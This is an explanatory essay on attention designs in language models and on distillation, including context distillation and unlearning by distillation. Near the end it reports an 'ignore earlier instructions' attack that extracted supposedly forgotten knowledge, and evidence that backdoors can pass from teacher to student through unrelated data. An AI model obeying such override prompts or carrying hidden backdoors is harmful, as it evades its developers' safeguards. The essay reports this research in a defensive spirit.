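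$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}\; v_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the lists. The first token needs one comparison, the second needs two and the $n$th needs $n$, so reading $n$ tokens takes $n(n+1)/2$ comparisons. That is about half a million for 1,000 tokens and 50 million for 10,000. The rest of the network processes each token separately, so its cost grows only in proportion to the length, and attention dominates the bill for long texts.

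Generating text also takes a lot of memory, because the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a *key-value cache* that grows with every token. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trace most later changes to attention back to these two problems.

### What an induction head does

Researchers at Anthropic first found induction heads in very small Transformers while working out step by step how those models reached their predictions. They did this work, known as *mechanistic interpretability*, for safety reasons. People who understand the structures behind a model's outputs may be able to fix present problems and anticipate later ones.

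An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". It relies on another attention head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the next one, so that "sat" carries a record that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head attends to the token with a matching record, "sat", and copies it into the prediction. Since this takes two layers, models with only one don't develop induction heads. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred together in training.

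Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads explain *in-context learning*, a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this ability as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. They followed 34 Transformers through training and disabled individual attention heads more than 50,000 times.

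Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short phase in which induction heads formed and most of its in-context learning ability appeared. This phase is visible as a bump in the training curve. Changing the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different time also shifted the jump in in-context learning to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of their in-context learning ability. Some induction heads also completed patterns when the earlier passage only resembled the current one, so they may do more than literal copying.

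The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues rated it as strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, but as medium and correlational for large models, because something else might have developed during the same phase of training. They described their overall case as circumstantial.

### Two tests and a layer built to pass them

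In December 2022 researchers at Stanford and the University at Buffalo used this work to diagnose one of the Transformer's rivals. A *state space model* carries a fixed-size summary of the text, the state $x$, from each token to the next:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is the current input, $y_i$ is the output, and training sets the matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$. The state stays the same size, so generating the thousandth token takes no more computation than generating the tenth. These models did well on audio and time series but worse than Transformers on text.

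To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) gave tiny two-layer models two artificial tasks. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears once within a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to recall the token that followed it the first time. In the associative-recall task, the model reads pairs such as *a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1*, then sees one of the letters again and has to give its number. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two existing state space layers, attention, and H3, the layer the team then built.

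| Layer | Induction-head task | Associative-recall task |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the older layers lacked two abilities: remembering the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens from different places in the text. H3 supplies both by combining two state space models with multiplication:

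$$\text{output} = Q \odot \text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big).$$

As in attention, the layer computes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from its input. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. $\text{SSM}_{\text{shift}}$ stores the last few inputs, and in this example it delays its input by one token. $\text{SSM}_{\text{diag}}$ can hold information until the end of the text.

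The team also chose weights by hand to show that H3 can solve associative recall. Their construction gives each letter its own unit in the layer. The next table follows the unit for *a* through the sequence *a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a*, where the right answer is 2. (The original construction writes the numbers in binary.)

| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
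| Shifted $K$: was the previous token *a*? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $V$: the current number | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Product, which enters the store | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contents of the store | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $Q$: is the current token *a*? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first multiplication admits only the 2 to the store. The second outputs it only when *a* appears again. The units for *b*, *c* and *d* hold 3, 4 and 1, but they output zero because the last token does not match their letters.

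The delay does the same job as the earlier head in an induction circuit, and the final multiplication does the same job as the induction head. Attention keeps every token and can search them later, whereas H3 has to store the right information as it processes the sequence. Using one unit per letter is practical with four letters but not with the vocabulary of a real language.

### How much the layer added

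The team then trained 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web text and compared their *perplexity*, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The Transformer's perplexity was 20.6.

| Layer | On its own | With two attention layers |
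|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

On its own, H3 was 3.0 perplexity points better than Gated State Spaces and nearly matched the Transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0 point, and this was the result people noticed. But a hybrid using Gated State Spaces also beat the Transformer, by 0.8. Once a model had two attention layers, replacing Gated State Spaces with H3 improved perplexity by only 0.2, or about 1%. Attention already performs recall very well, so a layer designed for recall added little.

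A pure H3 model came close to a Transformer in perplexity but did much worse on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. With 125 million parameters and no worked examples, it averaged 40.4%, compared with 50.8% for GPT-Neo, a Transformer of the same size, and 53.9% for the hybrid.

At 125 million parameters, the hybrid reached a perplexity of 10.7 on the Pile, a large public collection of text, after 10 billion tokens. A Transformer of the same size needed 15 billion to match it, so the hybrid as a whole had a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. Hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters kept a small lead over GPT-Neo, with a perplexity of 5.4 against 5.7 at the largest size.

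The hybrid also generated text faster than a Transformer. With a 1,536-token prompt, a 1.3-billion-parameter version produced 1,240 tokens a second, 2.4 times the Transformer's 520. With a 512-token prompt, it was about 1.5 times as fast. A hybrid with the older layer would probably have had much of this speed advantage, because that layer also keeps a fixed-size state.

Training speed depended on engineering work unrelated to induction heads. State space models needed fewer operations than attention on long texts but ran more slowly, because they made poor use of graphics processors. Fu and colleagues fixed this with FlashConv, an algorithm that reorganises a Fourier transform to suit the hardware. It doubled the speed of an older state space model on a benchmark of long sequences.

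### Why passing the tests was not enough

Hyena, a 2023 successor to H3, replaced attention with very long convolutions, which combine tokens using weights that depend on the distance between them. The Hyena paper also credited research on how Transformers work internally, including the induction-head paper. Like H3, Hyena solved the recall test and seemed close to matching Transformers on text.

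In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) tested that impression by training 17 language models on the same data. The researchers included Hyena's lead author and two of H3's. Attention still performed better, and recall explained most of the gap. The team identified tokens that complete a pair of words seen earlier in the same text but rarely in training, such as the surname when a person's full name appears again. These made up 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of attention's lead on average.

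An H3 model with 168 million parameters had a perplexity of 6.75 on these recall tokens, against 2.16 for a slightly smaller Transformer. On all other tokens the two were nearly equal, at 12.60 and 12.45. A Transformer with 70 million parameters did better on the recall tokens than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

The old test was too easy because each sequence contained only one query, always in the same position, and the vocabulary was smaller than the model's internal width. Real text requires many recalls, at varying distances, with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Arora and colleagues proved that to solve a harder version of the task, layers built from fixed convolutions and multiplication must get wider as the text gets longer, while attention layers need not. Their remedy was to make how a layer combines tokens depend on the tokens themselves. Adding a little attention,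 only at positions where a word pair repeats, closed 97.4% of the gap with attention.

Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published the same month, made a similar change to the state space model itself. Its rules for writing to the state and reading from it vary with the input, so the model can keep a name and discard a filler word. Dao had been a joint lead author of H3, and Mamba's basic block is a simplified version of H3's. Gu and Dao also tested Mamba on an induction-head task.

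### Hybrids in current models

Tan and colleagues traced the attention designs of 14 families of language models. None of the six releases they could classify from 2022 and 2023 was a hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 of 27 from 2026, up to 22 September. Their broad definition of a hybrid includes models that mix full attention with attention to nearby text, even if they have no state space layer.

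Of the 11 strong open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compared in September 2026, five use layers with a fixed-size state: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and three versions of Qwen3.8. The design has survived scaling to Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest H3 hybrid has.

H3's layer has not. None of the five uses it, or Mamba. Their layers belong to the family of *linear attention*, which replaces the exponential in the attention formula with a product $\phi(q_t) \cdot \phi(k_i)$ of transformed queries and keys. The model can then add each token's contribution to a running total,

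$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)^{\top} v_t,$$

and read from that total instead of going back over all earlier tokens. The versions in Kimi and Qwen also correct or fade old entries as they write new ones. Mamba-type layers do appear in other released models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0-H.

Only the attention layers keep a cache that grows with the text, so the memory saved depends on what share of the layers they make up. Kimi K3 and the larger Qwen3.8 models have one attention layer for every three linear ones, so their cache is about a quarter of what it would be with the same attention in every layer. The Granite 4.0-H models studied in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) have four attention layers out of 40, which cuts the cache to about a tenth. The total cost of running the model falls by less, because the rest of the network is unchanged.

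*Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison directly by converting trained Qwen3 models into hybrids. At a context of a million tokens, the original 1.7-billion-parameter model ran out of GPU memory, while the converted one could still run. The conversion took 2.3 billion training tokens, less than 0.01% of the number used to train the original models.

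Chen and colleagues chose which attention layers to keep by replacing one layer at a time and measuring the effect on recall and common-sense reasoning. They kept the quarter of layers whose replacement hurt recall most relative to common-sense reasoning. Researchers have thus used recall tests of this kind for longer than the layer that Fu and colleagues built to pass them.

Zeng and colleagues examined how trained hybrids carry out recall. They gave the models a list of eight pairs, such as *mango=wood*, and asked for the value of one key. When they cut Qwen3.5-9B off partway through its 32 layers, it did no better than chance unless the remaining layers included one particular attention layer. When they copied the output of the linear layers just before that layer from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model gave the first key's value in 97–99% of cases. In these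 models, therefore, the linear layers prepare the query and attention does the lookup. This fits the small difference between the two hybrids of 2022, since the non-attention layers don't have to be good at recall themselves.

### The case for a sliding window

A simpler way to limit the compute and memory attention uses is to let each token attend only to the most recent few hundred tokens, called a *sliding window*. The cache stops growing once it reaches the size of the window. Information can still travel further than the window, because each layer can pass it along by up to another window's length.

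Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, compared this method with models whose attention layers other researchers had converted to linear attention. They gave the original models a window of 64 tokens, including the first four tokens of the text, without further training. For 9 of 11 original models, this gave the best average on six standard tests. On MMLU, a test of knowledge, it preserved 93.2% of the original score on average, compared with 92.4% for the best conversion method. They argue that earlier papers missed this because most compared linear attention with a sliding window that dropped the first tokens, which is known to fail.

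Those six tests require little memory of the text, so a short window lowers scores only a little. Tasks that require a long answer are harder. On school mathematics problems, one Qwen2.5 model scored 75.6% with full attention, zero with the 64-token window, 41.7% with a 512-token window and 29.6% with the better of two linear conversions. On a test of finding and tracking information in long texts, the same model scored 98.6% with full attention, 22.7% with the larger window and 10.9% with the better conversion.

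The comparison also left out hybrids that keep some full-attention layers, the kind of model companies use. It shows that converting every layer of an already trained model to linear attention is a poor tradeoff. It is much weaker evidence about Kimi K3, whose developers trained it as a hybrid with full attention in a quarter of its layers.

Liu, He and Qiu (2026), in *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, come closer to that case. They trained hybrids from scratch, with three sliding-window or linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. Most had between 376 million and a billion parameters, and they checked their key conclusions at 3 billion. After training on passages of about 4,000 tokens, the sliding-window hybrids did better than the linear-attention ones on texts longer than any in their training data. After further training on passages of 32,000 tokens, the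 linear-attention hybrids did better. A developer who can train on long texts therefore has a reason to prefer linear attention, at least if the result holds for much larger models.

Companies have not agreed on a design. Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS combine full attention with sliding windows. MiniMax released models with linear attention, returned to full attention, and then adopted a sparse form that looks up selected parts of the text. K2-Horizon, another of the 11 strong models in the survey, uses full attention in every layer. The makers of the strongest closed models don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell which kind of attention those models use.

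### Did the induction-head paper cause any of this?

H3 worried some alignment researchers because it gave them a concrete example of a risk they had mostly discussed in theory, that understanding models better also helps people build more capable ones. The 2023 LessWrong post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as evidence of this risk and as a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research, though it expressed doubt that H3 or Hyena would bring powerful AI much closer or that designs of this type would become the state of the art.

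One commenter, who had co-written an earlier post on the subject, was less concerned. They wrote that other researchers had credited interpretability for their advances before, but that as far as they knew, none of those advances had contributed to leading models or kept working at larger scale. The commenter cited the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computation usually beat structure that people design into a system by hand. They considered attention an exception, along with a few other parts of the Transformer.

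Another participant expected interpretability to do more harm than good. They argued that improving capability is easier than alignment and has more people working on it, so a general discovery about how models work will mostly help capability. They preferred research aimed narrowly at models' values. Someone questioned this reasoning, replying that if capability is easy because there are many ways to improve it, one more makes little difference, whereas a problem with hardly any known solutions could benefit greatly from a new one.

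H3 supports the reply. A hybrid that used an older layer instead was only 0.2 points worse, so researchers could already get nearly the same result without drawing on induction heads.

Three years later, the view that no such advance had lasted is only partly right. H3's own layer has not lasted, but some of the strongest open models are now recurrent hybrids, contrary to the post's expectation, and H3 and its tests are part of their history. How much credit the induction-head paper deserves depends on what else was available at the time, which was a great deal.

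Fu and colleagues loosely modelled H3 on linear attention, which dates from 2020. In the same year, Gu, Dao and others published HiPPO, the method of compressing a sequence's history that gave H3 its name. Gated State Spaces appeared in June 2022, and its developers had already combined it with attention. Fu and colleagues also took their recall test, associative recall, from a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and Arora and colleagues trace the underlying problem to work on memory in 1969.

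The induction-head paper gave researchers another reason to take such a small test seriously. Fu and colleagues cited it for the claim that the ability to solve tasks like these accounts for most of a Transformer's in-context learning. This claim was more confident than the evidence for large models allowed, but it gave designers a target they could test with little compute. Arora and colleagues also say that the link between recall and in-context learning led researchers to use recall as a design tool.

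Without the induction-head paper, someone would probably have noticed the recall problem within a year or so, though this is a guess. State space models were visibly failing on text, the test for recall already existed, and the people who built H3 had been working on such models since 2020. The paper could account for a large part of the savings in today's hybrids only if the discovery would otherwise have taken much longer than that.

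### Retrieval heads and attention sinks

Two other discoveries about attention heads have made models cheaper to run. The first is that only some heads, called *retrieval heads*, retrieve information from far back in a text. The other heads mostly use recent tokens, so keeping the whole text in their caches wastes memory.

DuoAttention (2024) uses this difference. As Tan and colleagues describe the method, it gives each head an adjustable number that blends full attention with attention to only the recent tokens and the first few tokens. Training sets these numbers so that the model's output stays close to the original. The method then rounds each number so that every head uses one kind of attention or the other. Retrieval heads keep the full cache, while the others keep a small one of fixed size. If a quarter of the heads were retrieval heads, the cache for a very long text would shrink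 to roughly a quarter of its original size.

Retrieval heads are close relatives of induction heads, and Zeng and colleagues discuss both as ways Transformers look things up. Safety research may therefore have provided the example of tracing an ability to particular heads. But DuoAttention was designed to make inference more efficient, and it only requires measuring what happens when a head loses access to distant text, not explaining how the head works.

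The second discovery explains why the sliding window has to keep the first few tokens. In the attention formula, a head's weights on all the tokens add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. Transformers learn to put it on the first few tokens, whatever they are. These tokens are called *attention sinks*. An ordinary sliding window eventually drops them, and the model's performance collapses.

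Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues' StreamingLLM method avoids the collapse by keeping the first four tokens along with the most recent ones. It needs no training, and both DuoAttention and the sliding-window comparison of 2026 rely on it. Newer models can deal with the problem inside the network. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has learned sinks, which absorb unneeded attention weight without using real tokens. Kimi K3 and the larger Qwen3.8 models have gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by a learned factor that can reduce it towards zero when that output isn't useful.

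Attention sinks are an internal property of models, much like those that interpretability researchers look for. But people discovered them through an engineering problem, while trying to run models on long texts with a small cache, and alignment research had no evident part in the discovery or the fix.

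## Distillation as a safety method and as compression

Distillation, like the fix for attention sinks, began as an engineering method. Safety researchers used it for several purposes, and others later adapted one of their versions to save memory.

In distillation, one neural network, the *student*, learns to reproduce the outputs of another, the *teacher*. Averaging the predictions of several networks usually improves accuracy, but running them all takes a lot of computation. Rich Caruana and others had earlier trained a single small network to imitate such a group. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google introduced a more general method, which they used to make accurate models practical to run in products.

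An ordinary training label gives only the right answer, such as "BMW" for a photograph. A trained network also gives small probabilities to wrong answers, and these carry information, since it is far likelier to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck than for a carrot. To make such small probabilities large enough to learn from, Hinton and colleagues divide the network's raw scores $z_i$ by a *temperature* $T$ before converting them into probabilities:

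$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%, so the student learns little beyond the label. At a temperature of 5, they are 68%, 21% and 11%.

On a test of recognising handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. Training the smaller network to match the large one's outputs as well reduced its errors to 74. This comparison favours distillation, because the smaller network was first trained without the large one's protection against overfitting. In speech recognition, ten networks together classified 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 58.9% for one. A single distilled network reached 60.8% with a tenth of the computation needed to run all ten.

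Hinton and colleagues also removed every 3 from the images they used to train a student. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the teacher's outputs on other digits, which indicated which of those digits looked a little like a 3. A student can therefore learn things from its teacher that its training examples don't show.

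### A slow overseer and a fast copy

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, used copying to train models on tasks too large for a person to judge, such as designing a transit system. In their method, *iterated amplification*, a person $H$ breaks a question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the current model $X$, and combines the answers. The model then learns to predict the team's final answer directly. The improved model joins the next team, so in outline

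$$X_{n+1} \approx \text{Amplify}^{H}(X_n).$$

In one test task, the model is given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and must find where an item ends up after many applications. To apply the rule 32 times, the team uses one copy of the model to get the result of 16 applications, then another copy to apply the rule 16 more times from there. Once the model has learned to do all 32 in one step, the next team can do 64.

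Training a model to copy the answers keeps the amount of computation manageable. Ten rounds of splitting each question in two produce 1,024 parts, but the trained model answers the original question without splitting it. Proponents hope that human judgement will guide every step, which would make the method safer because nobody would have to train the model on a crude measure of success that it could learn to exploit.

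Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. The model learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, but used about twice as much compute per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. The extra compute is a positive alignment tax, though the method is intended for tasks where there would be no correct answers to train on.

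A distilled model learns only the slow system's answers and may reach them in a completely different way, so careful oversight of the slow system does not guarantee that the distilled model is safe. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of distillation in which the slow system also inspects the model during training.

The idea of copying a slow system into a fast one came from outside safety research. DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned chess and Go in a similar way, by training a network to imitate the results of its own slower search. AlphaZero could use the rules of the game to determine who had won, but iterated amplification has no such outside measure.

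### Training a prompt into the model

Askell and colleagues used distillation to make their models behave like a helpful assistant without the long prompt that had previously produced this behavior. The models could read 8,192 tokens at a time, and the prompt left room for only about 1,500, so it must have taken up roughly 6,700. Without special arrangements, the model had to process the whole prompt again for every query.

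In *context distillation*, the teacher is the original model with the prompt and the student is a model without it. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is text from a large collection, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The loss is zero when the two give identical predictions. If only two next words are possible and the teacher gives them 80% and 20%, a student that gives 40% and 60% has a loss of 0.33. At 75% and 25% its loss is only 0.007.

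Training a model on the text of a prompt has a different effect from giving it the prompt. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the list 1, 2, …, 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts that 64 comes next, while a model fine-tuned on the list learns to count but does not predict that a new text will begin with 64.

To make the training data, they had their 52-billion-parameter model read the prompt followed by other text, half of it ordinary training text and half questions and answers from Stack Exchange. At each position, they stored the model's 50 most likely next tokens with their probabilities. They then trained models of every size to match these probabilities. The smaller models therefore learned from a much larger model as well as from the prompt, so their results mix the two effects.

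Without the prompt or distillation, larger models wrote more toxic text. Both methods reduced toxicity, and the reduction grew with model size when the opening text was already toxic. At about 12 billion parameters, distillation worked about as well as the prompt. Distillation slightly improved the largest models' results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It made models slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage, and this effect did not depend much on model size. The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved at programming when given the prompt, but this doesn't show that distilled models improve too.

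Human raters preferred the prompted models to the distilled ones about 53% of the time. Shortening the prompt from fourteen example conversations to one worked nearly as well as distillation. The distilled model won 46% of its comparisons with the fully prompted one at both 13 and 52 billion parameters, and the model with the shorter prompt won 44% and 47%, respectively. By this measure, Askell and colleagues could have saved most of the computation used to process the prompt by shortening it, without any training. However, the raters were not very discerning, since they barely distinguished the 13-billion-parameter model from the 52-billion-parameter one.

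### What prompt caching leaves to save

If a company answers a million queries of 300 tokens each, the model reads 7 billion tokens with the full prompt and 300 million after distillation. For the 52-billion-parameter model, this saves about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.6% of its original training compute. Distillation also uses compute. If the teacher reads a full window of 8,192 tokens and the student trains on 1,500 of them, each training sequence uses about as much compute as two queries save. After roughly 190,000 queries, the compute saved would equal the compute used by a training run of 100,000 sequences.

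*Prompt caching* removes most of this advantage. When many queries begin with the same text, the software that runs the model can store that text's keys and values and reuse them, as *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) explains. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth as much as fresh ones. The table applies that discount to the example, using an invented price of $1 per million input tokens and leaving out the cost of generating the answers.

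| Method | Prompt | Questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, no caching | $6,700 | $300 | $7,000 |
| Full prompt, cached | $670 | $300 | $970 |
| Distilled model | $0 | $300 | $300 |

Distillation saves $6,700 compared with an uncached prompt, but only $670 compared with a cached one. Actual discounts vary. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) measured workloads in which cache traffic cost between 10% and 125% of the ordinary input price. The high end is presumably the charge for storing text in the cache.

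A cached prompt still takes up part of the context window, and each new token has to attend to it. But a company can edit a prompt in seconds, whereas context distillation needs another training run for every new text. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) calls this too slow for interactive use. Distillation therefore makes most sense for long texts that rarely change and that many people ask about.

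### From a safety prompt to long documents

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) applied context distillation to documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, such as financial filings and medical records. They wanted to reduce memory use, which prompt caching does not do. They report that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs 84 gigabytes to hold the keys and values of one 128,000-token text.

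One distillation method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a set of keys and values, the *cartridge*, to replace the much larger set the model would normally store for a document. The model first writes questions and answers about short pieces of the document. The teacher then reads these exchanges with the relevant piece in its context, while the student reads them with only the cartridge. Training adjusts the cartridge so that the student's predictions match the teacher's.

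On average, cartridges matched the quality of using the full document with 38.6 times less memory. When many users asked about different documents, the smaller memory let a server produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second at its peak. DuoAttention, the method based on retrieval heads, lost quality even when it compressed the cache only twofold.

Context distillation contributed part of this gain. In a test of translation from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, a cartridge trained with the distillation loss scored 33.5 on a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 24.9 for one trained on the same exchanges by ordinary next-word prediction. Making one cartridge for a model with 8 billion parameters took about half an hour on eight H100 processors, so the method is worthwhile only when users ask many questions about the same document. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested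 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

A 2026 method changed who writes the training text. A student that learns only from its teacher's answers gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore have the student answer without the prompt, and have the teacher, which sees the prompt, supply the probabilities it would have given each next token. The loss averages over many such answers $y$, each $n$ tokens long:

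$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t^{\text{student}}\,\|\,p_t^{\text{teacher}}\big)\right].$$

Here $p_t^{\text{student}}$ and $p_t^{\text{teacher}}$ are the probabilities that the two models give each possible token at position $t$, given the question and the answer so far. The student's distribution now comes first in the divergence, which discourages the student from giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in some of the tests. The mathematics prompt contained notes that the model had written while solving other problems, and the other prompts were instructions.

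| Model and task | No prompt | Prompt | Earlier context distillation | On-policy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medicine | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, spotting harmful text | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

The distilled models beat the prompted ones partly because they were also trained on questions that the prompted models were not given. For mathematics, Ye and colleagues chose the saved version of each model that scored highest on the test itself, which tends to inflate scores. They reported accuracy but not the time or money saved, though the mathematics notes could run to 16,384 tokens per query.

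Context distillation is credited to Askell and colleagues and to a paper that Charlie Snell, Dan Klein and Ruiqi Zhong published the following year. Distillation and long prompts were already common, so the method probably appeared at most a year earlier than it would have without Askell's safety team. It is also still applied to alignment prompts, its original use. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), which presents a way to store a text in a model's parameters faster and with less memory, names safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates.

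### Copying a model without its unwanted knowledge

Developers may want a model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping the rest. *Unlearning* methods train an already trained model to do badly on the chosen subject. They usually hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites research that found these methods no more robust to such fine-tuning than ordinary safety training.

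In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that unlearning lasts better when a fresh network is trained to match the unlearned model's outputs. Their first experiment helps explain why. They trained one model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. But when they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized network trained to match the same outputs was about as slow as the English-only model.

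Since the models' outputs were nearly the same, the difference had to be in their parameters. Training a model to give different outputs can leave the mechanism behind an old ability intact, so fine-tuning can reactivate it. A newly initialized network never had that mechanism, and is unlikely to learn much of it from the teacher's outputs.

Lee and colleagues got similar results with three standard unlearning methods. In each case the fresh copy resisted relearning better than the model it came from, and sometimes almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. To avoid paying for an entirely fresh copy, they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation:

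$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. With $\alpha = 0$ the model is intact, and larger values erase more of it. More damage made relearning harder but took longer to repair.

At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. But Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and a distillation step also requires running the teacher. If the teacher is the same size as the student, that adds about a third to the compute for each step, which raises the range to 80–107% and removes most of the saving. The method still needs labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

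A company that filtered its data before the first training run would avoid the cost of a second. Unlearning before distillation is most attractive to a company that already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one, because the unlearning then adds little cost and the alignment tax is close to zero.

The most realistic test used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and questions related to biological and cyber weapons. Distillation again made relearning harder, but the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods struck a similar balance between resisting relearning and preserving general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

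Other methods besides copying can make unlearning last. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents one that targets less prominent components of the model's internal representations and preserves MMLU scores. Developers could also confine dangerous knowledge to a separate module during training and switch that module off later.

Context distillation is a cheaper but less thoroughly tested form of unlearning. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to behave as though a prompt had told it to forget a subject. When told to ignore earlier instructions, a model that had only been prompted to forget Harry Potter revealed much of what it knew, but the distilled model still did not. Fine-tuning is a harder test than this kind of prompt.

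### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called *subliminal learning*. They prompted a teacher to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same original model, on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the teacher's, although the training data never mentioned that animal. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also demonstrated it in a smaller Qwen model.

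*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, can spread in the same way as a harmless trait like a fondness for cats. Removing suspicious text may not prevent this. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) points to studies in which traits still spread after the text was paraphrased, and even when its meaning contradicted them.

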